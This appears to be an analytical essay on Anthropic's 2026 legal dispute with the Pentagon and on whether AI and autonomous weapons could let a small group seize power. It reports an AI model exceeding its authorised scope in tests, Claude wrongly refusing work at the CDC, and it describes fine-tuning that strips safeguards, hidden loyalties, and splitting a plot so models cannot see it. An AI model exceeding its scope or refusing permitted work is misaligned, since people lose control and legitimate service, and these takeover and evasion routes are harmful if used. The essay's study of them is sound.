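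He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Location records, browsing histories and contact lists may each reveal little, and a government that obtained them lawfully once needed many analysts to make sense of them. AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone, so a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it once did.

Anthropic also could not stop an operation. The district court found that the company's limits on the military were purely contractual, and that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

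The two limits don't deserve equal weight. A manufacturer usually knows better than its customer what its product cannot do safely, so a supplier ought to make judgements like the warning about weapons. How much a government may learn about its citizens is a political question, and Anthropic was using a contract to fill a gap that Congress had left and was better placed to fill.

### Two laws and two rulings

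Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. The laws define a supply chain risk in similar words, but the outcomes of the cases depended on the differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
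| Court and date | federal district court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic | the government, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was left arguing only that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, just after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close here".

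The appeals court thought the dispute was about a contract. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the relevant part of Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion. He pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and still won its Pentagon contract, and that the government acted only after the company rejected its terms.

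The order of events supports Katsas's account of what started the quarrel, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing even unrelated business with Anthropic. That attempt suggests he wanted to punish the company as well as replace it.

Katsas also held that Anthropic manipulates Claude, as the Act uses the term, by training it to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought motive irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The article adds that the same reasoning could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

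On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them not to. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran while it moved to other models. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September officials expected to have moved all classified work by October. The change took about seven months, and the Pentagon could use Claude for most of that time. The refusal doesn't seem to have ruined Anthropic, since its shares began trading in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

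### Why fewer soldiers could mean fewer refusals

More reliable weapons would resolve Amodei's objection to using Claude in them but make another of his worries more serious. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he feared there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could direct an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had developed a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a slower version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). Put together, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

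1. A leader who wants to take or keep power by force needs many people to carry out the orders.
2. Some of those people may refuse, and leaders who expect this hold back.
3. AI systems and autonomous weapons will be able to do those people's jobs.
4. The machines will obey whoever controls them.
5. Other workers will not be able to stop the leader by striking, because AI can do their jobs too.

If all five are true, a small group could rule against the wishes of almost everybody else.

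Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus mainly on deliberate plots and describe three ways AI could help them: an institution's leaders might make its AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, somebody might train a hidden loyalty into a system that passes every test, or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking. They also expect AI that can replace workers to make a strike against a coup ineffective. A future coup leader might use software for the work that Berlin's power workers and officials refused to do for Wolfgang Kapp in 1920.

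Kulveit and his colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Automation can reduce that dependence without anyone plotting to do so, because each ministry, company and army has its own good reasons to automate. Automating the police and armed forces matters most, because a government that no longer has to worry about its security forces changing sides can ignore protests that would once have threatened it.

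The history of refusals partly supports the first two steps. German sailors stopped a naval battle in 1918, but China's leaders found other troops in 1989. The remaining steps are predictions about machines, and current weapons and AI models provide some evidence on each.

### How many people an armed drone needs

Unmanned aircraft need many people to operate them. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator, an early armed drone, in the air for 24 hours. A pilot and a sensor operator flew it from a ground station, and others took over when their shift ended. Mechanics serviced the aircraft, a separate crew near the runway handled take-off and landing, technicians maintained the satellite link, and analysts watched the video. Automatic take-off and landing have since reduced the work of operating the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, but it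 still normally flies with a crew of two.

The small attack drones used in Ukraine need far fewer people. A typical team has a pilot, a navigator and someone who fits the explosive. The drone flies once and blows up, so no mechanic has to overhaul it. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described a Ukrainian unit that used software from a company called Swarmer to coordinate several drones at once. With it, three people could run an attack that would otherwise have taken nine.

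In an invented example, plotters want to launch 3,000 small drones in two days, or 1,500 a day. If each team of three can launch ten drones a day, the plotters need 450 people. If software lets each team launch 25 drones at a time, ten times a day, they need only six teams, or 18 people, few enough for a plotter to choose from among friends and relatives.

The drones would still need workers to make, store, move and charge them, any of whom might refuse. But plotters with a full depot would need no deliveries during a coup as short as Kapp's, which lasted four days. A refusal by factory workers or mechanics would come too late to stop them taking power, though it could weaken a new regime that had to keep fighting for months.

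Drones can kill people in a square, but they can't search a building, guard prisoners or persuade a central bank to release money. The third step is therefore much closer to being true for killing than for governing a country afterwards.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what is appropriate. It does not require a human to approve every attack, although many people assume it does. A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

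The directive does require realistic testing and compliance with the laws of war. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces use them. Human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base from sudden attack are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive them when the military need is urgent.

None of this limits how many weapons one person may control, and the directive was never meant to prevent a coup. The directive is also department policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2023 act only requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about changes within 30 days. OpenAI's published contract language therefore offers less protection than its summary suggests.

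### Whether the machines obey

Some AI systems do more than anyone authorised. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A general planning a coup would be rash to rely on a system that might exceed its orders.

This does little to help the general's opponents, because the failures don't depend on whether an order is right. A soldier who refuses to shoot at a crowd has usually understood what the order means. A model that goes beyond its task might disrupt a massacre or start one. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control were also mistakes. They happened because the agency was using a commercial version that was not set up for its work, and Anthropic and its partners then fixed the problem.

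A weapon also doesn't need a model that understands politics. Software that recognises a human shape in a camera image can guide a drone towards it without identifying the person or who gave the order. It may miss or hit the wrong person, but it will not refuse. The fourth step is therefore already close to true of simple weapons, but doubtful for the general-purpose models that might plan operations or run ministries.

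Companies are working hard to make those models follow instructions more reliably, because ordinary customers want this too. If they succeed without also teaching the models which instructions to reject, the fourth step will become more plausible.

### Human soldiers as a safeguard

Human soldiers have a poor record as defenders of democracy. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 coup attempts, about half of them successful, and soldiers took part in most. Soldiers also commit atrocities. In March 1968, for example, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed Vietnamese villagers at My Lai. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than people do because they feel no fear or desire for revenge.

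Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, resisted at My Lai by landing between the American soldiers and a group of villagers and telling his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. He could do this because the army contained people who judged the same situation differently. A force of identical machines would have no equivalent of Thompson unless its designers deliberately provided for one.

Automation would also change who can stage a coup. A colonel cannot take over a drone force without authority to command it, so automated armies might protect presidents from their officers. They would do less to protect a country from its president. This trade-off is worthwhile where officers are the main threat to elected government, but not where the leader is.

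The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that armies can automate so thoroughly. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), he argues that AI works well in business because institutions give it tidy records, stable rules and agreed goals. War provides few of these, and the enemy tries to destroy them. In an earlier article with the economist Avi Goldfarb, he argued that as machines make prediction easier, human judgement and good data become more valuable. An army that buys more AI may then need more people to supply the data, set the system's goals and notice when it goes wrong. Factories that adopted numerical control likewise still needed machinists to watch the tools.

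This is a serious objection to the idea of a war without soldiers, but it is weaker when a government attacks its own citizens. A government already has maps of its capital, identity photographs, phone records and often street cameras. Protesters rarely have jamming equipment or weapons that could bring down drones. A ruler who wants to terrify people may also accept mistakes that a law-abiding army would not. The institutions Lindsay describes still matter, because officials have to keep the government's records up to date and could refuse to hand them over. Their refusal would matter less if AI could also do their jobs.

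### A model trained to refuse

Anthropic has tried to give Claude something like the soldier's refusal. In January 2026 it published a new *constitution*, a document describing the values and behaviour it trains the model to have. The document says that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This applies even to requests from Anthropic. The constitution gives much the same reason as Davidson and his co-authors, that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate.

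If one soldier in ten refuses an order, an army of 10,000 loses 1,000 soldiers and may carry on. Copies of a model, however, tend to respond to the same order in the same way, so nearly all of them would refuse or nearly none would. Training the model to refuse certain orders could therefore stop an entire force, but a trick that got around this training could make all the copies obey.

Plotters could also hide their purpose from the models they use. Soldiers on a street can see the crowd in front of them, while a model has only the information its users and sensors provide. Plotters could ask one copy to plan a route, another to schedule deliveries and a third to sort photographs, without showing any of them the whole plan. A forged emergency decree might be enough to make an illegal order look lawful.

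Anthropic could train the refusal out of Claude. Under the company's constitution for Claude, the model should not resist legitimate correction or retraining, so its refusal is closer to conscientious objection than to mutiny. The constitution also covers only general-use Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Anyone with a copy of the model's files could also retrain it to remove the refusal. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government with the files could keep trying.

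A government could more easily buy a different model. Since Katsas's ruling, American officials can also treat a trained refusal as grounds for excluding a supplier. The ruling may be a defensible reading of the Act, and commanders do need equipment that works. But they might regard a refusal as a fault in the very situation Anthropic designed it for.

### Several suppliers, and limits on command

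Armed forces could also buy their AI from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's system would not affect the whole force. Whether this helps depends on how the military divides the work. Suppose three suppliers' systems each have an independent 20 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order.

Suppose three suppliers each provide a system that has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing a plotter's order. If any one system can do the whole job, the plotter needs only one to obey. The chance of that is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single supplier. If the plotter needs all three, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Having several suppliers is therefore safer only when each controls something that the others cannot quickly take over.

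The Pentagon has good reasons to want the opposite arrangement, in which it can replace one supplier with another. That is how it managed without Claude. This safeguard could disappear if procurement officials asked for compatible systems or if two suppliers merged.

Limiting how many weapons one person may command would bring back some of the people that automation removes. The table is for a plot that needs all 10,000 drones in a force, on the assumption that each commander has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it.

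| Most drones one person may command | Commanders needed | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

Real plotters would do better than this, because they would choose people they trusted and might tell the rest that it was an exercise. A plot that needed only a tenth of the drones would also need only a tenth of the commanders. Even so, a strict limit makes a plot much harder to keep secret, and it doesn't depend on a machine's ability to interpret its orders.

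The strict limit would also be a disadvantage in war, because a country that needs ten times as many commanders as its enemy may lose. Generals would therefore ask for an exemption. A compromise would be to apply the limit only inside the country's own borders, where an army seldom has a legitimate need for thousands of armed drones.

If the limit were only Pentagon policy, the defence secretary could lift it quickly. Congress could put it into law, but the people who administer the command software might still be able to switch the limit off. Plotters would need their cooperation and would try to recruit them first.

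Nuclear weapons offer a partial model. Several officers must act together to launch an American land-based missile, but the president alone can give the order, and the officers' training is meant to ensure that they carry it out. Amodei suggests in his essay that oversight of powerful AI weapons might need to involve branches of government other than the executive. Congress or the courts could, for instance, hold one of the digital keys needed to use armed drones inside the country. A president could not then remove the safeguard alone, unless the contractor that built the lock had kept a way to open it.
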